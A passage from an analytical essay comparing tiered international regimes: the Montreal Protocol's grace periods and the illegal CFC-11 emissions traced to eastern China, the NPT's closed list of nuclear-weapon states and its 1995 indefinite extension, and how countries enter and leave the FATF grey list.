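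Measuring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma helped to locate the source by detecting pulses of CFC-11 in air from eastern China. Matthew Rigby and colleagues ran weather models backwards and estimated in 2019 that emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with the increase mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, because much of the world is too far from any suitable station.

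The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise. Most of the remaining emissions come from old foam and equipment that leak the gas.

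The illegal production began after the deadline for developing countries had passed, so it fell outside their extra time. A lack of funding alone does not explain it, because the Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants. Paying to close known factories does not stop someone from opening a secret one when the banned chemical is cheaper. Independent measurement exposed the breach, and the response shows that a large state will act on such evidence, at least when compliance is inexpensive and the treaty is popular.

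A similar gap exists today for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make one of the HCFCs. Measured emissions exceed what governments report. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily. They also discussed building measuring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them.

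### What the extra time achieved

The 1987 treaty included both the ten-year delay and the trade ban, yet China and India stayed out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the London meeting had created the Fund. This is the best evidence that extra time alone was not enough to bring in the two largest developing countries. However, the Fund may not be the only reason they joined, because the richer countries also agreed in London to eliminate CFCs completely, which made the old technology a worse investment for everyone.

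Russia was not on the developing-country list, so it faced the 1996 deadline for CFCs. It missed that deadline and stopped production only at the end of 2000, with foreign donors paying much of the expense. South Korea and Singapore had until 2010 and met that deadline without relying on the Multilateral Fund. Together these cases suggest that poorer countries needed help to pay for the change, while industrialised ones could manage with extra time alone. But Russia's economy was collapsing in the 1990s, and South Korea's exporters already had strong reasons to follow the standards in their main markets.

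Trade measures probably mattered more at the beginning than they do now. The ban on trading HFCs with states outside the Kigali Amendment does not start until 2033, yet 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties have already ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. Some may have ratified early because they expect the ban. Extra time has not led every country to ratify. Iran, Iraq and Qatar, which have the latest deadlines, are among the 22 parties that have not ratified, though war and sanctions may explain this more than the schedule does.

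Substitutes are the hardest factor to separate from the delay, because the delay helps to produce them. When richer countries have to switch first, their companies pay to develop alternatives and build the factories that make them cheaply. IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute, expected early cuts in HFCs to bring alternatives to market at competitive prices in time for developing countries to use them. A country that switches ten years later then pays less. If everyone had faced the same early deadline, poorer countries would have had to buy the alternatives while they were still scarce and expensive, and if everyone had waited, there might have been few to buy. The later deadline was therefore useful largely because richer countries had an earlier one, and it would have been much less valuable for a chemical with no prospect of a cheap replacement.

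## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's closed list of nuclear-weapon states

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, sets no dates for ending the differences between its tiers. It has 191 member states, even though those in the lower tier can never move up.

### The bargain

The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, contains four main sets of promises:

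- Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help other states make them.
- Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, meaning inspections and checks on nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear activities.
- All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to share equipment and knowledge for it.
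- All parties undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can check whether a non-nuclear state's plutonium is where it should be. The duty to negotiate on disarmament has no deadline and no inspectors, so a nuclear-weapon state can claim to be honouring it while building new missiles.

Some governments objected from the start. The General Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a reprint by the American Society of International Law, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). In the roll call printed by the IAEA, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and Argentina, Brazil, France and India were among those that abstained.

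### Why no state can move up

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five states met that test: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China. India exploded its first device in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea followed. None of the three can qualify, whatever their later conduct, because they first tested after the cutoff. A nuclear-armed state outside the treaty can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up its weapons. South Africa joined on these terms in 1991.

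The parties could in theory amend the date. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board of governors, so any one of the five can keep the list closed. The same combination must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

Promoting more states to nuclear-weapon status would defeat the treaty's purpose whatever criterion the parties chose. Promoting those that had built a bomb would reward the act the treaty exists to prevent, while a test based on clean inspection records would give the most trustworthy governments the right to build nuclear weapons. The OECD can admit another member without making the others less safe, but each new nuclear-armed state gives its neighbours a reason to want the same weapons.

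The two tiers can become equal only if the nuclear-weapon states disarm, and even then those states would keep their label. Britain, for example, would still count as a nuclear-weapon state after scrapping its last warhead, because it exploded a bomb in 1952.

### A decision after 25 years

The treaty was not permanent at first. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes the negotiators' compromise in Article X(2), under which a conference would decide, twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". Koremenos regards this limited term as insurance for states that could not foresee how the bargain would turn out.

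It was unclear whether Article X(2) was a sunset clause, because governments disagreed about what would happen if the conference reached no decision. Some thought the treaty would expire. Thomas Graham, general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that it would remain in force until the parties agreed otherwise. This reading suited his government, which wanted a permanent treaty, but it was never tested.

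The voting rule for extending the treaty was more favourable to the non-nuclear states than the rule for amending it, which gives the nuclear-weapon states a veto. A majority of the parties could decide on the extension, and the nuclear-weapon states had no veto over that decision.

### The options in 1995

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, and 175 of the treaty's 178 parties took part. ACRONYM's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report by a disarmament research group, recorded the preferences 116 parties expressed in the opening debate.

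| Option | What would follow | Support in the opening debate |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty has no end date | 78 states, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France |
| Single fixed period | On most legal readings, the treaty ends with the period | Nigeria |
| Rolling extension | One fixed period follows another | Indonesia, Iran, Myanmar, Papua New Guinea and Thailand |
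| Venezuela's version | After 25 years, a new conference chooses among the same options | Venezuela and Kenya |

China would accept either indefinite extension or rolling periods of at least 25 years. Seven Arab states opposed indefinite extension as long as Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, stayed outside the treaty. A single fixed period had almost no support because it would probably have ended the treaty. Even Nigeria said it did not want the treaty to lapse.

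The supporters of rolling extension had different default rules in mind. Indonesia first proposed that each further extension should depend on the nuclear-weapon states reaching specific disarmament agreements during the current period. The draft it eventually submitted with ten other states was much weaker, since each new 25-year period would begin automatically unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise.

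By 5 May, when the drafts were due, Canada had 103 sponsors for a simple indefinite extension, well above the 90 needed for a majority. The number later rose to 111, against 14 for Indonesia's draft. Mexico separately proposed indefinite extension with recommendations on disarmament. In *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, Rauf and Johnson (1995) suggest that rolling extension might have won wider support if leading members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, had proposed it months earlier.

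### The package and the missing vote

Canada and its allies could have forced a vote, but the parties wanted to decide by consensus if possible, according to Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, found that many supporters of permanence also wanted firmer commitments on disarmament. He took up a South African proposal and negotiated a package of three decisions with about 25 delegations:

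1. **A stronger review process.** Review conferences would continue every five years, with preparatory meetings in most of the years between. They would set future goals as well as judge past performance.
2. **Principles and objectives.** The parties would complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 and negotiate an end to the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in weapons. The nuclear-weapon states would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals.
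3. **Extension.** The parties recognised that a majority supported indefinite extension and decided that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. Opponents could let this wording pass without saying that they agreed with the majority.

The disarmament commitments were political rather than legal. In *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (Welsh, 1995), Peter Goosen, a South African delegate, said this was because South Africa did not want conditions that could end the treaty if the nuclear-weapon states failed to meet them. This protected the treaty, but it also let those states break their promises without automatically losing anything. Iran nonetheless called the extension "conditional", while the nuclear-weapon states regarded each decision as independent.

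The Arab states wanted a separate resolution naming Israel. The United States refused to name Israel unless the text also named Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which had not joined the treaty either but had no nuclear facilities. The compromise named no states and called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and for every state in the region to join the treaty. The Arab states would not sponsor this weaker text, so the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom sponsored it instead.

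On 11 May Dhanapala announced that a majority existed and that he would take the three decisions as adopted unless he heard an objection. Nobody objected, and the Middle East resolution passed in the same way. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) records the dissent that immediately followed. Malaysia denied that there was consensus and said a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Nigeria, Syria and Egypt said they could not support indefinite extension. In the afternoon session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995), Iraq complained of "the tyranny of the majority".

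Indonesia's ambassador, Nugroho Wisnumurti, told Welsh that more than 38 non-aligned countries had opposed indefinite extension until the last minute. ACRONYM estimated that perhaps a third of all parties would have refused to accept the extension without the accompanying decisions.

Delegates also disagreed about how the majority had formed. Wisnumurti accused the United States and some European governments of pressuring smaller states. Adolfo Taylhardat resigned as head of Venezuela's delegation when his government dropped its own proposal and backed Canada's. He said that in hard times a powerful country only had to remind a poorer one of the help it gave. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, replied that threats would often have backfired and that most states had made up their own minds. Rauf and Johnson accept that the pressure was sometimes heavy, but argue that most states had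 already concluded that the treaty served their security. Rauf had served in the Canadian delegation, so he was not a neutral observer. A secret ballot would have been better evidence of what states wanted, but supporters of permanence opposed one.

### Did the non-nuclear states give up their leverage?

Before 1995, the nuclear-weapon states needed the non-nuclear states to agree to extend the treaty. Critics of making the treaty permanent say the non-nuclear states gave up this leverage for promises that nobody could enforce.

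Events in the months before the conference support the critics. According to ACRONYM, in January 1995 the United States dropped its demand for a right to leave the planned test ban after ten years. On 23 March the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate for talks about fissile material. On 6 April, eleven days before the NPT conference opened, Britain and France stopped asking for exceptions that would have allowed some tests. The end of the Cold War made these concessions easier, but it does not explain why so many came just before the deadline. China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May, four days after the extension, and France announced in June that it would resume testing.

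The non-nuclear states may not have been able to use the same leverage again. Under Indonesia's final draft, the treaty would have continued in 2020 unless a majority voted to stop it. Malaysia, which supported the draft, acknowledged that this amounted to an indefinite extension. To gain anything from the vote, states would have had to threaten to end a treaty that also restrains their neighbours. Most governments would have lost more than they gained by carrying out that threat, and Washington and Moscow would have known it. Venezuela's version would have required a new decision after 25 years, so it might have produced another round of concessions, but at a greater risk to the treaty.

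The non-nuclear states lost a favourable voting rule. In 1995 a majority of the treaty's parties could decide on its extension without the agreement of the nuclear-weapon states. A review conference needs consensus to adopt a final document, so any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block criticism of its own record.

### Promises and results

| Promise in 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A complete test ban by 1996 | The General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, but it still lacks ratifications that it needs to take effect |
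| Negotiations to end production of fissile material for weapons | No treaty |
| Systematic reductions in nuclear arsenals | Large cuts, but no limits on American and Russian strategic weapons since February 2026 |
| Efforts towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons | No such zone, and Israel remains outside the treaty |
| No nuclear supplies to states that refuse safeguards on all their facilities | An exemption for India in 2008 |

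Nuclear arsenals have shrunk more than the critics' argument would suggest. Malaysia told the conference that the two largest nuclear powers had 40,000 warheads in 1995, slightly more than in 1970. By January 2025 the world total was 12,241, and Russia and the United States held 90 per cent of it, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). If the counts are comparable, the two countries' arsenals grew slightly in the treaty's first 25 years, then shrank by more than 70 per cent after it became permanent.

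Permanence may not have caused the cuts, since the two countries had already agreed to large reductions before the conference as their relations improved. But their last treaty limiting strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, leaving them without binding limits for the first time since 1972, as the president of the General Assembly pointed out in UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

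Only two of the six review conferences since 1995 have agreed on a substantive final document. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and in 2010 the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan. The other four conferences, in 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026, failed to agree on a substantive final document. Two of the five conferences up to and including 1995 had succeeded, so failure is not much more common than before, although three failures in a row are new.

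The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without agreement, and its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not say who had blocked it. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), the United States and Iran had argued throughout about Iran's nuclear programme. The United States accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Iran accused the United States of attacking its nuclear facilities unlawfully. The United States and Israel had begun a war against Iran on 28 February, and Iran was refusing inspectors access to sites the United States had bombed in June 2025.

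*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) observes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2022, Russia blocked the final document because it referred to a nuclear power station in Ukraine that Russian forces were occupying. A lack of leverage over disarmament therefore does not fully explain the failures. But agreement in 2026 would have achieved little, because negotiators seeking consensus had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START.

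Defenders of permanence reply that it gave every party security. A non-nuclear state benefits most from its neighbours' promises, which are worth more if they have no end date. Goosen said that South Africa felt safer without nuclear weapons than with them. The treaty had seen only two violations in 25 years, and the number of states close to building a bomb had fallen. Westdal added that permanence made the duty to disarm permanent.

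This reply is strong for states whose rivals are all in the treaty, but much weaker for Egypt, which told the conference that it was being asked to accept unlimited obligations while Israel accepted none. The reply explains why states want the treaty to last, but not why the nuclear-weapon states would disarm under a lasting treaty.

### India's exemption

India is the hardest case for a closed list. It never joined the treaty, so it did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons. But its 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common export rules. From 1992 the group required most customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The parties to the NPT endorsed the same rule in 1995, partly to pressure India, Israel and Pakistan, as ACRONYM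 reported.

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India after the United States campaigned for the exemption. India could now buy reactors and fuel for its civilian programme while keeping its nuclear weapons. In return, it agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and align its export controls with the group's rules.

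Supporters of India's exemption argued that it rewarded responsible conduct. India had not been caught selling weapons technology, unlike the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, whose network supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. India would not give up its weapons, and the 1967 cutoff meant it could not join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, so refusing all trade would have left more of its reactors without inspection. The exemption gave India a reason to behave well that the treaty could not provide. The United States has since given India a better export-control status.

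Critics argued that it rewarded defection. Argentina and Brazil had also abstained in 1968, but both later joined the treaty and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. India obtained much the same access to nuclear trade without giving up its weapons. Imports could also help its weapons programme indirectly. If, hypothetically, India mined 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors needed 250, importing those 250 tonnes would raise the amount available for weapons from 50 tonnes to 300. The example does not show that India used its uranium this way, but safeguards on the imported fuel would not prevent it.

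Both sides have a point, because supporters were judging India's conduct since 1974 and critics were considering what other governments would learn from the decision. The suppliers strengthened the critics' case by granting the exception to one country without publishing general criteria that others could meet. Pakistan asked for similar treatment but did not receive it, and could plausibly attribute this either to its worse record or to India's value as an American partner. The exception did not change India's formal rank. India applied to join the suppliers' group in 2016, but China objected that India had not signed the NPT.

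### The prohibition treaty

Since non-nuclear states cannot join the top tier, some have tried to abolish it. Malaysia said in 1995 that it wanted to outlaw nuclear weapons the same way as chemical and biological ones. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third*. They also may not let other states station nuclear weapons on their territory.

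All parties have the same duties under the new treaty, and no state keeps a special status because it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. A nuclear-armed state can join if it takes its weapons out of service and commits to a timetable for destroying them. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined, however, so the treaty does not bind the states it was meant to change.

The prohibition treaty had 75 parties, equivalent to about 40 per cent of the NPT's membership, and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026. America's NATO allies have stayed out, as have Japan and Australia. These states rely on American nuclear protection, so they benefit from the hierarchy without being at the top of it.

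Supporters of the new treaty objected to unequal treatment, but they also emphasised the suffering that nuclear weapons cause and the lack of progress on disarmament. They have not abandoned the NPT. VNA's *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that participants in the review conference said the two treaties complement each other. South Africa, which proposed the 1995 package, chaired that conference. Its continued support for both treaties suggests that a government can value the promise not to spread nuclear weapons while rejecting the idea that five states should keep them.

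### What near-universal membership shows

Nearly every state has joined the NPT, and any party may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. This suggests that most states prefer the treaty to a world without it, although they may also stay because leaving could bring suspicion, sanctions or the loss of nuclear supplies.

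The non-nuclear states' continued membership in the treaty is not good evidence that they accept the ranking. In Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam's experiment, students who could not move up from a lower group favoured collective protest outside the rules. The non-nuclear states have also protested collectively, but mostly through conferences and a new treaty rather than by leaving or building weapons. This may be because they depend on one another's promises, whereas the students had no comparable reason to protect the arrangement they disliked.

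Treaty membership can be a poor guide to how a state views its rank, as Tanzania's case shows. Tanzania voted against the treaty in 1968 and stayed out until 1991 because it considered the treaty discriminatory. At the 1995 conference, it said that indefinite extension would leave those inequalities intact, but that it was firmly committed to the treaty.

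## The FATF grey list

Any country can leave the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) by completing a written plan, whereas no reform can move a state into the top tier of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The G7, a group of large industrial economies, created the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. The FATF later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Under its standards, the 40 Recommendations, governments should make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and should find out who really owns each company. The FATF has about 40 members, and most other countries take part through regional bodies. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) puts the network at more than 200 jurisdictions and observers.

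The FATF updates two lists after its plenary meetings each February, June and October. Countries on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have weaknesses that they have promised to fix. *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial supervisor FIN-FSA, explains that the FATF does not require extra checks on customers from these countries, but encourages its members to consider its findings when they assess risk. The FATF does call for extra checks for countries on the black list, which have more serious weaknesses. In the worst cases it also calls for countermeasures, such as closing the branches of North Korean banks.

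A grey listing therefore works mostly by making banks and investors cautious, and the FATF relies on this. According to its *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, the FATF's public warnings pressure countries to improve in order to keep their position in the world economy.

### From evaluation to removal

A country usually reaches the grey list and leaves it in seven steps:

1. **Mutual evaluation.** Assessors from other countries rate its laws against the 40 Recommendations. They also rate how well its system works in practice against 11 "immediate outcomes", for example whether prosecutors convict money launderers.
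2. **Referral.** Poor ratings send the country to the FATF's International Co-operation Review Group.
3. **Observation period.** The country normally has a year to make improvements before the formal review and possible listing.
4. **Action plan.** If it has not improved enough, the FATF draws up a plan with it and asks for a high-level political commitment. Its officials can discuss the reviewers' analysis with them face to face before the plenary puts the country on the list.
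5. **Progress reports.** The FATF reviews the country's progress at its plenaries. A country with no immediate deadline may skip a report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June 2026.
6. **On-site visit.** Once the country has completed all or nearly all of the plan, assessors visit to check that the reforms are under way and likely to last.
7. **Plenary decision.** If the visit goes well, the next plenary decides whether to remove the country.

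Any one of four results in an evaluation triggers a referral:

- The country fails, or only partly meets, at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations.
- It does so on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover subjects such as the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, customer checks and suspicious payments.
- It gets a low or moderate rating on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two low ones.
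- It gets a low rating on at least six outcomes.

Under the outcome tests, a country with seven moderate and two low ratings is referred, but one with nine moderate ratings and no low ones is not. A country can also enter the process if it refuses to join a regional body or to publish its evaluation promptly, or if a member or regional body nominates it over a specific risk.

Côte d'Ivoire went from listing to removal in two years. The FATF listed it on 25 October 2024, found on 19 June 2026 that it had substantially completed its plan, and removed it on 30 October 2026 after a visit, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2024) shows that Algeria, Angola and Lebanon were added on the same day as Côte d'Ivoire. Algeria left in June 2026, but Angola and Lebanon are still on the list.

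The plenary is not formally obliged to remove a country after a finding of substantial completion, but recent practice comes close to such an obligation. The FATF made that finding for four countries in June (FATF, 2026), and all four left the list in October. This practice gives a listed government much more certainty than North Macedonia has had in its dealings with the European Union.

By default, a country stays on the grey list when a deadline in its plan passes. Haiti joined the list in June 2021 and Cameroon in June 2023, and by June 2026 both had missed every deadline in their plans. The FATF acknowledged their progress and told them to continue.

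### More attention to large financial centres

Almost any very poor country would fail the FATF's tests. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that Giles Thomson, who became the FATF's president in 2026, said 84 per cent of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries had a low rating. If those ratings were spread evenly, each country would have a low rating on about nine of its 11 outcomes, and six are enough for referral. But a small bank in a poor country may matter little to international crime.

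In October 2024 the FATF therefore changed which referred countries it reviews first. It now gives priority to its own members, countries that the World Bank classifies as high-income (unless they have two banks or fewer), and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets (FATF, 2024). The earlier asset threshold was $5 billion. Least developed countries no longer have priority unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and they may get longer to improve, according to Business Standard.

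The FATF was still listing least developed countries in February 2025, when it added Laos and Nepal. None of the four countries it added in 2026 was in that category, but four is too few to establish a trend, and all four had been evaluated by the end of 2024, before the current round of evaluations produced any results.

### Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa

| Country | Joined the list | Action plan | Left the list |
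|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | June 2018 | 27 items, then 7 more | October 2022 |
| United Arab Emirates | March 2022 | 7 areas of reform | February 2024 |
| South Africa | February 2023 | 22 items | October 2025 |

Pakistan had already been on the list from 2012 to 2015. The United States and several European governments nominated it again in early 2018, mainly over groups such as Lashkar-e-Taiba, which carried out the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. Pakistan's 27-item plan included stopping cash couriers, freezing the assets of groups under UN sanctions and prosecuting their financiers. The deadline was September 2019, but the following month the FATF found that Pakistan had largely completed only five items. The count rose to 14 in February 2020, 21 that October and 26 in June 2021.

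The last item required Pakistan to investigate and prosecute the senior leaders of these groups, which was politically much harder than amending banking rules. A court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing in February 2020, days before a plenary. The timing suggests that the list influenced the prosecution, but also that the government may have been acting to impress foreign observers.

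The FATF also gave Pakistan a second plan, with seven more items, in June 2021 because a separate evaluation in 2019 had found weaknesses in its controls on money laundering. Pakistan completed both plans by June 2022, hosted the assessors that summer and left the list in October, three years after its original deadline.

The United Arab Emirates had better resources and fewer domestic obstacles. Its evaluation, published in 2020, found few money-laundering prosecutions for a financial and gold-trading centre of its size. Its plan called for more requests to other countries for evidence, more reports of suspicious transactions, more prosecutions, and action against companies that evade sanctions. The Emirates created a central office to coordinate the work, completed the plan by October 2023 and left the list in February 2024. The United States moved the country up in its export-control rankings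 in 2026, though these have their own criteria.

South Africa is a member of the FATF, the body that listed it. Its 2021 evaluation found weaknesses in all 11 outcomes, partly because officials had weakened the police and prosecutors during the corruption scandals of Jacob Zuma's presidency. Parliament amended a series of financial laws in December 2022, but two months later the FATF listed South Africa together with Nigeria (Politicsweb, *South Africa greylisted*). Enforcement took longer than changing the law. By February 2025 South Africa had completed 20 of its 22 items, and the last two, which it completed by June, concerned investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering and terrorist financing. It left the list in October, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025).

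In both Pakistan and South Africa, prosecutions took longest. A government can draft a law in months, but it needs investigators, evidence and independent courts to convict powerful people. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found a similar difference among candidates for European Union membership, which adopted technical rules more readily than rules that threatened the people in office.

### The list after October 2026

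FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions in June. The October plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). This leaves 18:

- **Africa:** Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam
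- **Middle East:** Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen
- **Americas:** Bolivia, the British Virgin Islands, Haiti and Venezuela
- **Europe:** Bosnia and Herzegovina

Countries on the grey list can have very different amounts of work left to do. When the FATF added Kuwait in February 2026, the country had made significant progress on most of its evaluators' recommendations and had three areas left to fix. Iraq had nine when it was added in June. A bank that looks only at the list cannot see this difference.

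Most countries leave the list. Of the 21 on it in February 2024, as reproduced in KnowYourCountry's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 23 February 2024* (2024), 14 had left by October 2026. Four of the remaining seven, Haiti, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen, have suffered war or a collapse of public order. Over a longer period, the FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions by October 2024 and removed 85 of them after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, published by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. A government placed on the list can therefore expect to leave it if it still controls its territory and institutions.

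Countries can also move from the grey list to the black list, or return to the grey list after leaving it. The FATF moved Myanmar to the black list in October 2022. It has told Vietnam to make tangible improvements by February 2027, or it will consider its next steps. Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list* reports that Iraq returned to the grey list eight years after leaving.

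### What listing does to capital flows and laws

The best-known estimate of the grey list's effect on a country's finances comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Kida and Paetzold. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It estimates that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of national output. Foreign direct investment, in which foreigners build or buy businesses, fell by an estimated 3.0 per cent of output, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and other investment, which includes bank loans, by 3.6 per cent. These three figures add up to more than 7.6 because the paper estimates each one separately.

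Investors may avoid a country for the same reasons that the FATF lists it, such as corruption or weak courts, which makes the effect of listing hard to isolate. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method that starts with a large set of economic and political variables, selects those that help to predict either capital flows or listing, and then compares countries that are similar on them. The method cannot correct for factors missing from the data, such as a political crisis that scares investors just before a listing. The estimate is also an average, so the effect on individual countries may differ. The Emirates attracted more foreign direct investment in 2023, while on the list, than in 2022, although the increase might have been larger without the listing.

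Other studies have found smaller effects or none. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, and found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) examined international bank flows for 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found no general penalty for listing. The three studies measure different things, and a country could lose a few large investments while its number of payments hardly changed. Still, the size of the loss remains very uncertain, so 7.6 per cent is not a reliable forecast of what a listed country would lose.

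Listing may change government policy even if the average loss is small, because ministers do not know in advance whether their country will lose more than average. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse examined how long countries took to pass laws against terrorist financing that met FATF standards. She used survival analysis to estimate how listing changed the chance that a country without such a law would pass one in the next period. Listed countries passed these laws sooner, and the effect was stronger in countries whose banks were more closely tied to international markets.

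Morse's result fits Hurd's second motive, the calculation that obedience is in one's interest, better than it fits a belief that the ranking is legitimate. If governments complied mainly because they respected the FATF, their exposure to foreign banks should have mattered less. The result is limited as evidence of the list's overall effect, because listed countries often get technical help along with the pressure, and that help may account for some of the difference. Comparing listed and unlisted countries can also understate the effect, because some governments pass laws to avoid being listed at all. Morse also measured the adoption of laws, which is weak evidence that anyone enforces them.

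### Criticisms and the FATF's replies

Many governments complain that the FATF's members write the standards, vote on the lists and treat themselves more gently. An experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), partly supports this complaint. Posing as customers, they emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries, and requested companies that would hide their identity. Firms in tax havens, many of which had been under international pressure for years, asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries.

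The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, its president from 2024 to 2026, said she wanted to hold the most developed countries particularly accountable, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Dirty money watchdog signals greater scrutiny of wealthy nations* (2024). The FATF has also begun to invite a few non-members to attend its meetings as individual jurisdictions, where they can speak but not vote. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), financial crime specialist Tom Keatinge said the 2024 changes reflected the FATF's intention to fit its evaluations to each country's level of risk, but that it should also apply higher standards to the international financial centres that handle illicit money. None of the 18 jurisdictions now on the list is an individual member of the FATF.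 The plenary adopted new evaluations of Mexico and the United States in October 2026, for publication in December, and these will be an early test of whether members face the same consequences as non-members.

Critics also argue that countries reform on paper and stop once they leave the list. The FATF has tried to prevent this. Since 2013 it has rated results as well as laws, and it sends assessors to a country before removing it. In the latest round of evaluations, countries with shortcomings get a list of key actions to complete within three years (FATF, 2025). But many action plans include increasing investigations and prosecutions, and a government can do that by charging minor offenders while leaving powerful ones alone. Iraq may have returned to the list because its reforms faded, or because the FATF now tests effectiveness more strictly than it did when Iraq left.

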